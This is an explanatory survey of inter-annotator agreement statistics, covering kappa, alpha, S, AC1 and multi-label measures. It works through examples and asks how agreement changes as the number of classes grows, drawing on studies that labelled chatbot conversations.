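# Annotator agreement and the reliability of labels when there are many classes

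## Labels, annotators and how agreement is measured

Annotator agreement, also called inter-annotator, inter-coder or inter-rater agreement, is the extent to which people choose the same labels when they independently label the same material. Researchers who build datasets for training or testing AI systems measure it because they usually have no existing answer key and will use the annotators' labels as one. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, psychologists and communication researchers devised most of the agreement statistics for studies in which people sorted texts or interview answers into categories. Computational linguists adopted them after Jean Carletta recommended one in 1996.

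Many labelling tasks now offer dozens of options, and often several of them fit the same item. With more options, annotators who guessed would agree less often. Whether actual agreement falls toward that level, as is commonly thought, therefore depends on the kind of agreement being measured.

### Items, classes and labels

Suppose a team has 1,000 messages that people sent to a chatbot and wants to know what they are about. Each message is an item, so the number of items, N, is 1,000. Each option on the annotators' list is a class, and K is the number of classes. With K = 2, the list might be "work" and "not work". The instructions for this split in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of not work. With K = 10, the list might contain broad topics such as writing, programming, health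 and shopping. With K = 30, it might divide writing into editing, translation, fiction and business letters. Real schemes can be nearly this large. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had a language model sort 202,590 conversations into 24 topics that OpenAI had defined.

A message such as "plan a cheap week of meals for my diabetic father" is about food, health and money. In a single-choice task the annotator has to pick one of the K classes, while in a multi-label task they may tick several or none. Single-choice labels are simpler to score but lose information. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which allowed one code per message, notes that its counts describe each message's dominant move and not everything in it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the same problem with a scheme of three classes: asking for information, having a task done, and expressing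 oneself. Most of the expressive conversations also contained a request. The human annotator gave the label "expressing" to only 35% of the conversations that the model labelled that way.

The number of annotators per item is n, and an annotator can be a person or a model. A majority label is one that more than half of the annotators chose, such as "health" if n = 3 and two choose it. Three annotators choosing between two classes always produce a majority, but with ten classes there may not be one. If five annotators split two, one, one and one, the class with two votes is only a plurality label. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people and a language model each assigned one of seven topics to each of 100 chatbot prompts. All three chose the same topic for 57 prompts and three different topics for 4.

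The reference label, also called the gold label or ground truth, is the one that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Studies obtain it in different ways. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used the majority label of three annotators. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the judgement of one team member who did not see the model's answers, and they dropped the ambiguous cases, which left 194 of 200 conversations. Dropping such cases probably makes the model look a little more accurate, because a second person would be most likely to disagree on them.

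### Raw, chance and corrected agreement

In this example, two annotators, A and B, sort 100 of the messages into "work" and "not work". The counts below come from a worked example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), where the classes are two kinds of utterance.

| | A: work | A: not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: work | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: not work | 10 | 50 | 60 |
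| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Raw agreement, P_o, is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. Here each message has one pair of annotators, who agreed on 20 + 50 of the 100 messages, so P_o = 0.70. With three annotators, each message has three pairs, and a two-to-one split counts as one agreeing pair out of three.

Chance agreement, P_e, is the agreement we would expect if the annotators' answers had nothing to do with the messages. A says "work" 30% of the time and B 40%. If they answered at random at these rates, both would say "work" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the messages and "not work" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so P_e = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54.

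Corrected agreement puts the two figures together:

corrected agreement = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The denominator is the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement, and the numerator is the difference between observed agreement and chance agreement. In the example, the result is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, so 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and negative values are possible.

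One reason for the correction is the number of classes. Two people who pick at random, using every class equally often, agree on half the messages when K = 2, on a tenth when K = 10 and on a thirtieth when K = 30, so raw agreement figures are not comparable between class lists of different lengths. The other reason is prevalence, meaning how often annotators use a class across all items. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a text of just over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words), of which only about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text, but their corrected agreement would be about −0.01. Artstein and Poesio show that when one of two classes is rare, the corrected figure is close to the share of one annotator's rare-class items that the other annotator also put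 in that class.

### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

These three coefficients all have the form above, or an equivalent one. They differ in how they set the chance level and in the data they can use.

| | Class frequencies behind P_e | Annotators | Missing answers | Partial matches | Value for the 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each annotator's own | two | no | only in a weighted version | 0.348 |
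| Fleiss' kappa | pooled over all annotators | any number, the same for each item | no | no | 0.341 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled, with a small-sample correction | any number | yes | yes | 0.344 |

Cohen's kappa compares only two annotators, so a team of three gets three values. *Working with AI* (2025) reports 0.51, 0.58 and 0.41 for the three pairs of annotators on one yes-or-no task. Fleiss' kappa gives a single figure. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa, so a paper that reports just "kappa" leaves it unclear which coefficient it used. With two annotators and unordered classes, Krippendorff's alpha approaches Scott's pi as the sample grows, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) explain clearly in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. The last column shows that alpha does not equal Cohen's kappa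 when two annotators have answered everything, although James (2026) writes that it does in *Counting on Consensus*, a recent survey of agreement measures.

Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether to calculate chance agreement from each annotator's own class frequencies or from pooled ones. If A uses "work" less often than B, separate frequencies give a lower P_e than pooled ones (0.540 against 0.545 in the example), so Cohen's kappa, which uses separate frequencies, is higher. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a defect, because a systematic difference between annotators is a form of unreliability and should not raise the score. Artstein and Poesio think the choice depends on the purpose. Usually a team tests agreement on a sample and then has single annotators label the rest, so it needs to assess the procedure rather than A and B, and pooled frequencies suit that purpose.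 But if the team wants to decide how far to trust the labels on which A and B agreed, separate frequencies are more suitable, because agreement between two people with opposite leanings is better evidence than agreement between two who lean the same way. Artstein and Poesio add that the difference between the two scores is small in practice and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

The choice of chance level has a bigger effect with an older coefficient, S, which treats all K classes as equally likely. For the 100 messages, S is 0.40. A designer can raise S by adding classes that no one uses, and this weakness matters when the list of classes is long. An unused class has a frequency of zero, so it doesn't change the two kappas or alpha.

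Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements instead of agreements. If annotators disagree at a rate D_o, and chance alone would produce a rate D_e, then alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e. When answers are missing, alpha compares only the answers that an item has. An item with m answers yields m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each weighted by 1/(m − 1), so that every answer counts once however many annotators skipped the item. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a table of four annotators, twelve items and five classes, with 7 of the 48 answers missing. One item has only one answer, which is excluded because it can't be paired. Alpha for the table is 0.743.

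Alpha accounts for partial matches through a difference function, a table of how far apart each pair of classes is. With unordered classes, every mismatch counts as 1. A team with 30 topics could instead count a mix-up of "editing" and "business letters" as half a disagreement. The function can also compare whole sets of labels in a multi-label task. The choice of function can change the result a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff use ratings of how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.76 if near misses count for less.

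### Reliability and validity

All these figures measure reliability (whether annotators give the same labels as one another), not validity (whether the labels are right). Artstein calls reliability a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correct labels, and Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses who share a prejudice and so give the same false account. This could easily happen with the chatbot messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's model labelled 15 of the 194 conversations as work when the person had labelled them personal, mostly because people use office language for private matters. Annotators who made the same mistake would agree about those messages and be wrong. Their accuracy, a, the probability that one annotator gives the correct class, would be lower than their agreement suggested.

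According to Artstein, agreement is evidence of reliability only when annotators work from written guidelines, come from a well-defined population, label a representative sample and work independently. If they discuss a case before labelling it, their agreement may reflect the discussion rather than the guidelines.

Low agreement is harder to interpret than high agreement. Some disagreements are errors, where an annotator misread the message or forgot a rule and would change the label on a second look. Others are differences of interpretation, where two careful people read the same message and guidelines and still choose different labels. For this reason, James warns against taking low agreement as proof of bad data, and suggests keeping the spread of labels for subjective tasks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* had three annotators label 100 messages as collaborative or directive. Fleiss'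 kappa was only 0.506, even with two classes, and the paper attributes this to how interpretive the distinction is.

One check is to ask annotators how sure they are. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, an annotator rated their confidence for each of the 100 prompts. They agreed with the model on 89% of the prompts where they felt confident, 66% in the middle band and 41% where they felt unsure. Disagreement was therefore concentrated on the prompts the annotator was less sure about, whereas careless slips would be spread evenly. The figures don't show whether those prompts have two defensible answers or one that is hard to find.

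### What counts as enough agreement

Papers often compare their agreement coefficient with 0.67 and 0.80, two thresholds from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Carletta passed them on to computational linguists as a rule that a value above 0.80 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had proposed the lower threshold very cautiously, and he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers tend to use a more generous scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *When Less Is More* (2026) still uses this scale, for a kappa of 0.872 among three annotators who sorted work queries.

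No theorem justifies any of these cutoffs. The statistics page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on what the labels are for, then shows two rival scales. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.80 went with annotation of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cutoff fits every purpose and point to useful datasets at about 0.70. For the newspaper ratings, where alpha was 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff put the chance that the true value is below 0.70 at about 1% and the chance that it is below 0.80 at about 95%, so the same data easily pass the lower cutoff and clearly fail the higher one.

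A threshold for alpha is also meaningless without the difference function, which measures the distance between two answers. Artstein and Poesio had annotators mark the passage of a dialogue that an expression refers back to, and got alpha values from 0.122 to 0.998 in one experiment, depending on the function they used. Some papers also treat human agreement as a ceiling on the score a model can reach, but that is a separate and disputed claim.

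### From two classes to thirty

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, two human annotators labelled the same 100 prompts with 7 broad topics and with 25 narrower ones. Raw agreement was 76% with the 7 topics and 73% with the 25, and Cohen's kappa was 0.715 and 0.70. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 0.16 for the 7 topics and 0.10 for the 25. Raw agreement was slightly lower with the longer list, and kappa fell even less, but a difference of three prompts is too small to prove much either way.

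Comparisons between studies are even weaker, because their lists of classes differ in more than length. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reported far lower agreement with two classes than *When Less Is More* did with three. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied two three-class schemes to the same 194 conversations, each time comparing one person's labels with the model's. Kappa was 0.82 for work, coursework and personal use, and 0.55 for asking, doing and expressing. Confusable classes, which annotators often mistake for one another, can lower agreement more than having many classes does.

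A team about to give its annotators thirty topics therefore needs to know whether agreement falls as the number of classes grows, after correcting for the lower level of chance agreement. It also needs to know how many annotators must label each message for their joint label to be reliable, and how much the extra labelling will cost. With five annotators per message, for example, 1,000 messages require 5,000 judgements.

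## Theory: agreement on a single choice as classes are added

In a single-choice task, a longer list of topics usually lowers both chance agreement and raw agreement. Chance-corrected agreement can rise or fall, depending on how much each of them drops.

### How far chance agreement falls

When K classes are equally common, two annotators who guess at random both pick any given class with probability 1/K². Summing over the K classes gives the chance level of agreement, P_e = K × 1/K² = 1/K.

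In practice some classes are more common than others. If p₁ is the share of all answers that go to class 1, p₂ the share that go to class 2, and so on, then

P_e = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of the utterances in a dialogue are statements and 5% are requests for information, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared class shares, so it can't fall below the square of the largest share. Suppose 80% of the messages are about programming and the other topics have equal shares of the remaining 20%. Chance agreement is 0.68 with two classes, 0.644 with ten and 0.641 with fifty, and it will stay above 0.64 however many rare topics the team adds.

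Dividing 1 by P_e gives the number of equally common classes that would produce the same chance agreement. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, the 7 topics were equivalent to about six equally common classes, and the 25 topics to about ten. The 18 extra topics therefore lowered chance agreement only about as much as going from six equally common classes to ten would have.

### Annotators whose accuracy stays the same

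Now suppose the two annotators read the messages and make their mistakes independently. The K classes are equally common, and each annotator picks the correct class with probability a and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 classes uniformly at random.

They can agree in two ways. Both are right with probability a². Or both make the same mistake: each annotator picks a particular wrong class with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), and there are K − 1 wrong classes, which gives (K − 1) × ((1 − a)/(K − 1))² = (1 − a)²/(K − 1). Raw agreement is therefore

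P_o = a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1)

These annotators use every class equally often, so P_e is 1/K. Corrected agreement is then (K × P_o − 1)/(K − 1), which simplifies to

corrected agreement = ((Ka − 1)/(K − 1))²

| Classes (K) | Chance agreement | Raw, a = 0.7 | Corrected, a = 0.7 | Raw, a = 0.9 | Corrected, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
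| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

As classes are added, raw agreement between two annotators who are each right 70% of the time falls from 0.58 toward 0.49, which is a², the probability that both are right. Corrected agreement rises toward the same limit. With two classes, 70% accuracy is not much better than chance, and two annotators who are both wrong always agree. With fifty classes, a guesser would be right only 2% of the time, so 70% accuracy is far better than chance, and the two rarely make the same mistake.

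*Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) describes a model by Perreault and Leigh in which an annotator knows the correct class with probability s and otherwise guesses evenly among all K. The annotator's accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/K, and solving for s gives (Ka − 1)/(K − 1), the quantity squared in the formula. Corrected agreement is therefore s², the probability that both annotators know the answer. An annotator who gets 70% of items right knows the answer for only 40% of them when there are two classes, but for 67% when there are ten.

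"Equally good annotators" could mean annotators with the same accuracy or annotators who know the same share of the answers, s. If accuracy stays the same as classes are added, corrected agreement rises. If s stays the same, raw agreement falls but corrected agreement doesn't change.

Bakeman and colleagues (1997), in *Detecting Sequential Patterns and Determining Their Reliability with Fallible Observers*, similarly found that equally fallible observers of behaviour get a lower kappa with a few codes of uneven frequency than with many codes of roughly equal frequency. A fixed kappa threshold is therefore stricter for short lists of codes than for long ones. By the formula above, a kappa of 0.80 requires about 95% accuracy with two classes and about 90% with ten. For this reason, Bakeman (2022), in *KappaAcc*, recommends asking whether observers are accurate enough instead of whether kappa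 is large enough. The paper suggests 85% or 90% accuracy as a reasonable goal but admits that any cutoff is arbitrary. With 85% accuracy, kappa would be 0.49 for two equally common classes and 0.69 for ten.

### Classes that annotators cannot tell apart

This model's weak point is its assumption that annotators stay as accurate when classes are added. An annotator who can tell that a message is about writing may not be able to tell whether it is about editing or business letters.

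Take an extreme case. Annotators recognise five equally common topics without a single error. The team then splits each topic into m equally common subtopics that the annotators can't tell apart, so they pick one of the m at random. They always land in the same topic, and they choose the same subtopic with probability 1/m. There are now 5m classes, so P_o = 1/m, P_e = 1/(5m), and

corrected agreement = (1/m − 1/(5m)) / (1 − 1/(5m)) = 4/(5m − 1)

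Corrected agreement is 1 before the topics are split. It falls to 0.44 when each topic is split into two parts, 0.21 with four parts and 0.08 with ten.

The claim that agreement drops toward chance is true when the new classes divide the old ones by distinctions that annotators can't see. If annotators can see the distinctions, raw agreement falls only to about a², and chance-corrected agreement may well rise.

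Most real splits lie in between. If annotators pick the right half of a topic 80% of the time, the ten-class list gives a raw agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and a corrected agreement of 0.64. At 90%, the corrected agreement is 0.80.

An agreement coefficient can be the same whether errors are spread evenly across classes or confined to pairs of similar classes. With ten classes, annotators who are right 70% of the time and spread their errors evenly have a raw agreement of 0.50 and a corrected agreement of 0.44. The annotators with five topics each split in two have the same figures, although they are right only 50% of the time. Their errors coincide more often because each item has only one likely wrong answer. Merging classes distinguishes the two cases. Rejoining the split topics raises corrected agreement from 0.44 to 1, but no merger changes it when errors are evenly spread.

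### What merging classes does to kappa

Merging classes can raise or lower kappa, although teams with poor agreement often do it expecting the coefficient to improve. Merging can't lower raw agreement, because it turns disagreements between the merged classes into agreements and doesn't affect agreement on other items. Kappa can still fall because merging also raises chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves that, apart from trivial cases, every agreement table with three or more classes has a pair of classes whose merger raises kappa and another pair whose merger lowers it. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends the result to more than two annotators.

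Under a condition Schouten published in 1986, merging two classes raises kappa if the ratio of observed to expected confusion between them is larger than the ratio of observed to expected disagreement in the whole table. The first ratio is the share of items on which the annotators confused the two classes, divided by the share expected by chance. The second is (1 − P_o)/(1 − P_e).

Warrens applies this to an example from Cohen's 1960 paper, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality types for their oldest child. The S values below follow from the same figures.

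| Classes | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types separate | 0.70 | 0.492 | 0.55 |
| Types 1 and 2 merged | 0.82 | 0.308 | 0.64 |
| Types 1 and 3 merged | 0.80 | 0.524 | 0.60 |
| Types 2 and 3 merged | 0.78 | 0.560 | 0.56 |

Merging types 1 and 2 lowers kappa, even though the parents confused these two most often, for 12% of the children. They are the most common types, and chance would produce this confusion for 33% of the children. The ratio of observed to chance confusions is 0.36, well under the 0.51 for the whole table. For types 2 and 3, the observed rate (8%) is close to the chance rate (9%), so merging them raises kappa. If the aim is a higher kappa, the pair with the most disagreements is therefore not always the one to merge.

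S, the older coefficient that treats all classes as equally likely, ranks the three mergers in the opposite order. It depends only on raw agreement and the number of classes, so the merger that removes the most disagreements raises it most. Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, proved that there is always a merger that raises S, and showed with an example that there may be none that lowers it.

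Repeatedly merging classes can change kappa substantially. In one of Warrens's examples, a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons has five classes and a kappa of 0.182. Depending on which classes are merged, kappa can rise to 0.406 or fall to −0.282. A kappa reported after merging is therefore hard to interpret unless the team explains why it merged those classes. Warrens warns against using statistics alone to improve a scale, since the merged classes may be more reliable but make less sense.

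Merging classes can raise or lower kappa. *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average* (Warrens, 2011) showed that the kappa for the full list of classes is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by merging the classes in every possible way of a given kind (for example, each class against all the others). Unless these kappas are all equal, some must be higher than the original and some lower.

This also means that a single kappa for thirty topics can hide large differences in agreement between them. Warrens's paper on S includes a table showing how two neurologists classified 149 patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Kappa for the four classes was 0.208. When each class was compared with the rest, kappa was 0.337 for "certain", −0.022 for "probable", 0.118 for "possible" and 0.424 for "doubtful" or less likely. The neurologists had some agreement beyond chance at the two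 ends of the scale and little or none in the middle. For 22% of the patients, one wrote "probable" where the other wrote "certain". Merging these two classes raises S from 0.24 to 0.53. A team with a disappointing kappa should check agreement on each class before deciding that it has too many classes.

### High raw agreement with a low kappa

As the gene-renaming example showed, corrected agreement can be close to zero even when annotators agree on almost everything. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives another example, in which two raters marked each of 125 people "+" or "−". Both marked 118 people "+", and they disagreed on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03, below chance. Researchers call this the kappa paradox, although it also affects pi and alpha.

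*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) isolates the effect of one very common class on kappa, using two examiners' ratings of 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, 52 of them as "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the paper redistributes the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and leaves the disagreements unchanged, kappa rises to 0.77.

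Gwet's analysis shows why. If annotators are equally accurate on both classes, raw agreement doesn't depend on how common each class is, but chance agreement does. For two annotators who are right 90% of the time, raw agreement is always 0.82. Gwet's equations give a kappa of 0.64 if half the items belong to the first class, 0.25 if 5% do and 0.07 if 1% do.

A dominant class also lowers kappa on longer lists. Suppose one topic really covers 80% of the messages and the others share the rest equally. For the annotators who are right 70% of the time, with errors still evenly spread, kappa is 0.11 with two classes, 0.24 with ten and 0.25 with fifty. With equally common classes it was 0.16, 0.44 and 0.48. Kappa still rises as the team adds classes, but a low kappa on a long list may be due more to one very common class than to the length of the list.

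Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect of kappa. Gwet thinks it is, and would expect the two raters of the 125 people to have high reliability. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that any reasonable measure has to account for how common the classes are. If two annotators each answer "yes" to 90% of the items, they can disagree on at most 20% of them, so a raw agreement of 80% would be the lowest possible. In Gwet's example, the raters used "−" seven times between them and never for the same person. Those data don't show that the raters can recognise a "−", and kappa reflects this, but seven answers are also too few to show that they can't. If the rare class matters, the team needs a sample with more of it, and a different coefficient won't make up for having too few examples.

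### The dispute over chance models

The paradox arises because the coefficients rest on different assumptions about how annotators would answer by chance. Pi and kappa assume they would use each class as often as they actually did, whereas S assumes they would use all K classes equally often. For the same data, S is never lower than pi, and the two are equal only if the annotators used all classes equally often.

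William Scott raised the main objection to S in 1955, which is that unused classes inflate it. In the earlier example of 100 messages, adding 28 unused classes would raise S from 0.40 to 0.69. Gwet replies, in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, that adding dummy classes to get a better score is malpractice, and that statistics shouldn't have to correct for a rigged study. This reply seems too hasty, because classes can go unused without anyone trying to raise the score. If a team writes a list of thirty topics for a year of messages, several may well not occur in a sample of 100.

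A stronger defence of S is that most labelling projects leave annotators free to use the classes as they like. Warrens reports that Brennan and Prediger prefer S in that case, and accept kappa when annotators know in advance how many items belong to each class. Artstein and Poesio object that even if no one knows the class frequencies in advance, researchers can estimate them from the annotators' answers, as pi and kappa do.

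Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, assumes that annotators guess on only some of the items, and that agreement is due to chance only if at least one of them guessed. With two classes, a guess leads to agreement half the time. It is hard to know how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates this from the balance of their answers. Guesses would divide evenly between the classes, so a lopsided result suggests little guessing. If p is the share of "+" answers, the estimated rate of guessing is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all answers are the same. The chance level is half of this, P_e = 2p(1 − p). For the 125 people, P_e is 0.05 and AC1 is 0.94, whereas pi was −0.03.

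Vach and Gerke object that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent annotators *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, AC1 rises for a given raw agreement as one class becomes more dominant, while kappa falls. AC1 can also be high when the annotators' answers are unrelated. In the dialogue with 95% statements, annotators who ignored the utterances would agree on 90.5% of them, and AC1 would be about 0.90. When two annotators each say "yes" to 90% of the items and disagree as often as those rates allow, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Gwet proved that AC1 has less bias than its rivals, but Vach and Gerke point out that the "true" value in that proof comes from the same guessing model as AC1. They also say that no one should apply the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, since it was made for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

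*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports that in simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when several annotators made yes-or-no judgements. This stability is a practical advantage only if AC1 measures what the team wants to know.

When there are many classes, the choice between S and AC1 hardly matters. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance level of AC1 for K classes as the sum of all p(1 − p), divided by K − 1. This is never more than 1/K, the chance level of S. With thirty classes, neither coefficient subtracts more than about 0.03, so reporting either one is nearly the same as reporting raw agreement with no correction for chance. Kappa, pi and alpha still subtract a lot if one class is very common.

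Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, argue that kappa, pi and alpha assume annotators deliberately answer at random as much as they can, which no one does. They also argue that these coefficients partly measure how evenly the items are spread over the classes. They base part of their case on a controlled experiment with seven coefficients. Defenders of kappa can answer that it doesn't require annotators to answer at random. Vach and Gerke treat independent answers only as a benchmark for the real ones.

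Moss asks which coefficient recovers the probability that two annotators both know the answer. S recovers it exactly if annotators who don't know the answer guess evenly among all classes, and kappa does if they guess each class as often as it really occurs. Neither assumption will be quite true in practice, so Moss simulated 2 to 20 annotators and 2 to 10 classes under various departures from them. The average error of S never exceeded 0.04, while that of kappa reached about 0.35 when the real class frequencies were very different from how often annotators guessed each class. Moss recommends reporting both kappa and S. AC1 comes from a similar model but doesn't measure this probability.

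Reporting two coefficients is already common advice. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives both kappa and AC1, because most judgements in its test were positive and the two were likely to diverge. Readers can infer from a wide gap between them that one class dominates, though they could see this more directly from the class frequencies.

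Moss's result applies less well to long lists of similar classes, because the guessing model assumes that an annotator either knows the correct class or guesses independently of it. An annotator who hesitates between "editing" and "business letters" but would never choose "health" doesn't fit this assumption. For the five topics split in two, S is 0.44, which under the model would mean that each annotator knew the correct class for two-thirds of the messages, when they always knew the topic and never the subtopic.

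## Theory: agreement when an item can carry several labels

In a multi-label task, annotators decide for each of the K classes whether it applies to the item. As K grows, two annotators become less likely to choose exactly the same set of classes, but they often agree on a larger share of the individual decisions because both leave most classes unticked. The same labels can therefore look unreliable or nearly perfect, depending on whether a team compares whole sets or individual decisions.

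### Why whole sets rarely match on a long list

Annotators either tick each class or leave it blank, so K classes allow 2ᴷ different answers: 32 with five classes, 1,024 with ten and just over a billion with thirty. They use very few of these, but thirty classes still allow 4,526 answers with at most three ticks per item.

Two annotators give an item the same set of labels only if they agree on every class. If they agree on each of K classes 97% of the time, and disagreements are independent across classes, they choose the same set with probability 0.97ᴷ. That is 86% with five classes, 74% with ten and 40% with thirty.

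Real disagreements are not independent. If A ticks "editing" and B ticks "business letters", they disagree on two classes. With thirty classes and 97% agreement on each, there are 0.9 disagreements per message on average. If these always came in such pairs, with no more than one pair per message, 55% of the messages would match exactly. The share of exact matches could range from 10% to 97%, depending on how the disagreements cluster.

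The calculation also exaggerates the effect of a longer list, because 97% agreement is a much weaker result with thirty classes than with five. Suppose each annotator ticks 1.5 classes per message on average, and all classes are equally common. With five classes, they tick each class for 30% of the messages, and 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.93 per class. With thirty, they tick each class for only 5% of the messages, and 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. If kappa were 0.68 for both lists, the annotators would match exactly on 49% of the messages with five classes and 40% with thirty. Most of the drop from 86% to 40% comes from assuming the same raw agreement for both lists.

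The 97% agreement on the longer list means little because most of it comes from classes that neither annotator ticked. Of the thirty classes, the annotators on average both tick about one per message, differ on 0.9 and both leave 28 unticked. They agree on only 54% of the classes that at least one of them ticked, compared with 90% on the list of five.

*Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects Into One-Or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) reprints an example from 1981 in which thirty child psychiatrists diagnosed 27 cases. Three or four psychiatrists assessed each case, and each psychiatrist could give a case up to three of twenty diagnoses. Their raw agreement on "organic mental disorders" was 96%. In 103 of the 108 pairs of answers, both psychiatrists said the diagnosis did not apply. They disagreed in four pairs and agreed that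 it applied in one. Kappa for this class, calculated from the same counts, is 0.43.

### Comparing two sets of labels

In the following example, two annotators choose from ten topics, five of which neither of them uses.

| Message | A's topics | B's topics | Classes they differ on | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a cheap week of meals for my diabetic father | food, health | food, health, money | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
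| Fix the grammar in my essay | writing | writing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Help me dispute a hospital bill | health, money | money, writing | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| What should I eat in Lisbon? | travel | food | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is dental insurance worth it? | health, money | health, money | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of items with identical sets of labels, which is two out of five here. The most lenient measure counts any shared label as agreement and gives four out of five.

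Hamming agreement is the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which the annotators agree. They differ on 5 of the 50 decisions, so the agreement is 0.90. With the same ticks, it would be 0.80 if the list had only the five topics they used and 0.97 if it had thirty.

Jaccard similarity is the number of classes both annotators ticked, divided by the number that at least one of them ticked, so classes that neither ticked have no effect. For the first message it is 2/3, because the annotators ticked three topics between them and had two in common.

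*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced MASI, which multiplies Jaccard similarity by 1 if the two sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. B's answer to the first message adds a topic to A's, so the score is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. For the hospital bill, each annotator has a topic the other left out, so the score is 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11.

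None of these figures allows for chance. According to Moons and Vandervieren, Juan Mezzich and colleagues proposed a correction for Jaccard similarity in 1981. They compared every answer with every other answer, regardless of item, and took the average similarity as the chance level. The ten answers above form 45 pairs with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.24, so corrected agreement is (0.60 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.47. This equals Krippendorff's alpha with Jaccard distance as the difference function, and alpha can use the other measures in the same way.

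| Measure | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared label | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Hamming | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Class-by-class kappa, pooled | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Jaccard | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| MASI | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Exact match | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Augmented kappa | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Class-by-class kappa treats each topic as a separate yes-or-no task. The two annotators agree on four of the five messages for every topic that either of them used, but Cohen's kappa is 0.62 for health and for money, 0.55 for food and for writing, and 0 for travel, which B never ticked. Kappa is undefined for the five unused topics because chance agreement is 1. A team can average the five defined values, which gives 0.46, or average P_o and P_e over all ten topics and put those averages into the formula, which gives a pooled kappa of 0.53.

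Pooling is usually better than averaging. Moons and Vandervieren cite a 2008 simulation by De Vries and colleagues in which the pooled value was almost always closer to the true kappa than the average was, especially when chance agreement was 0.6 or higher. In a multi-label task, chance agreement is at least that high for any class that annotators tick for fewer than about 28% of the items. When the list of classes is long, nearly all of them are that rare.

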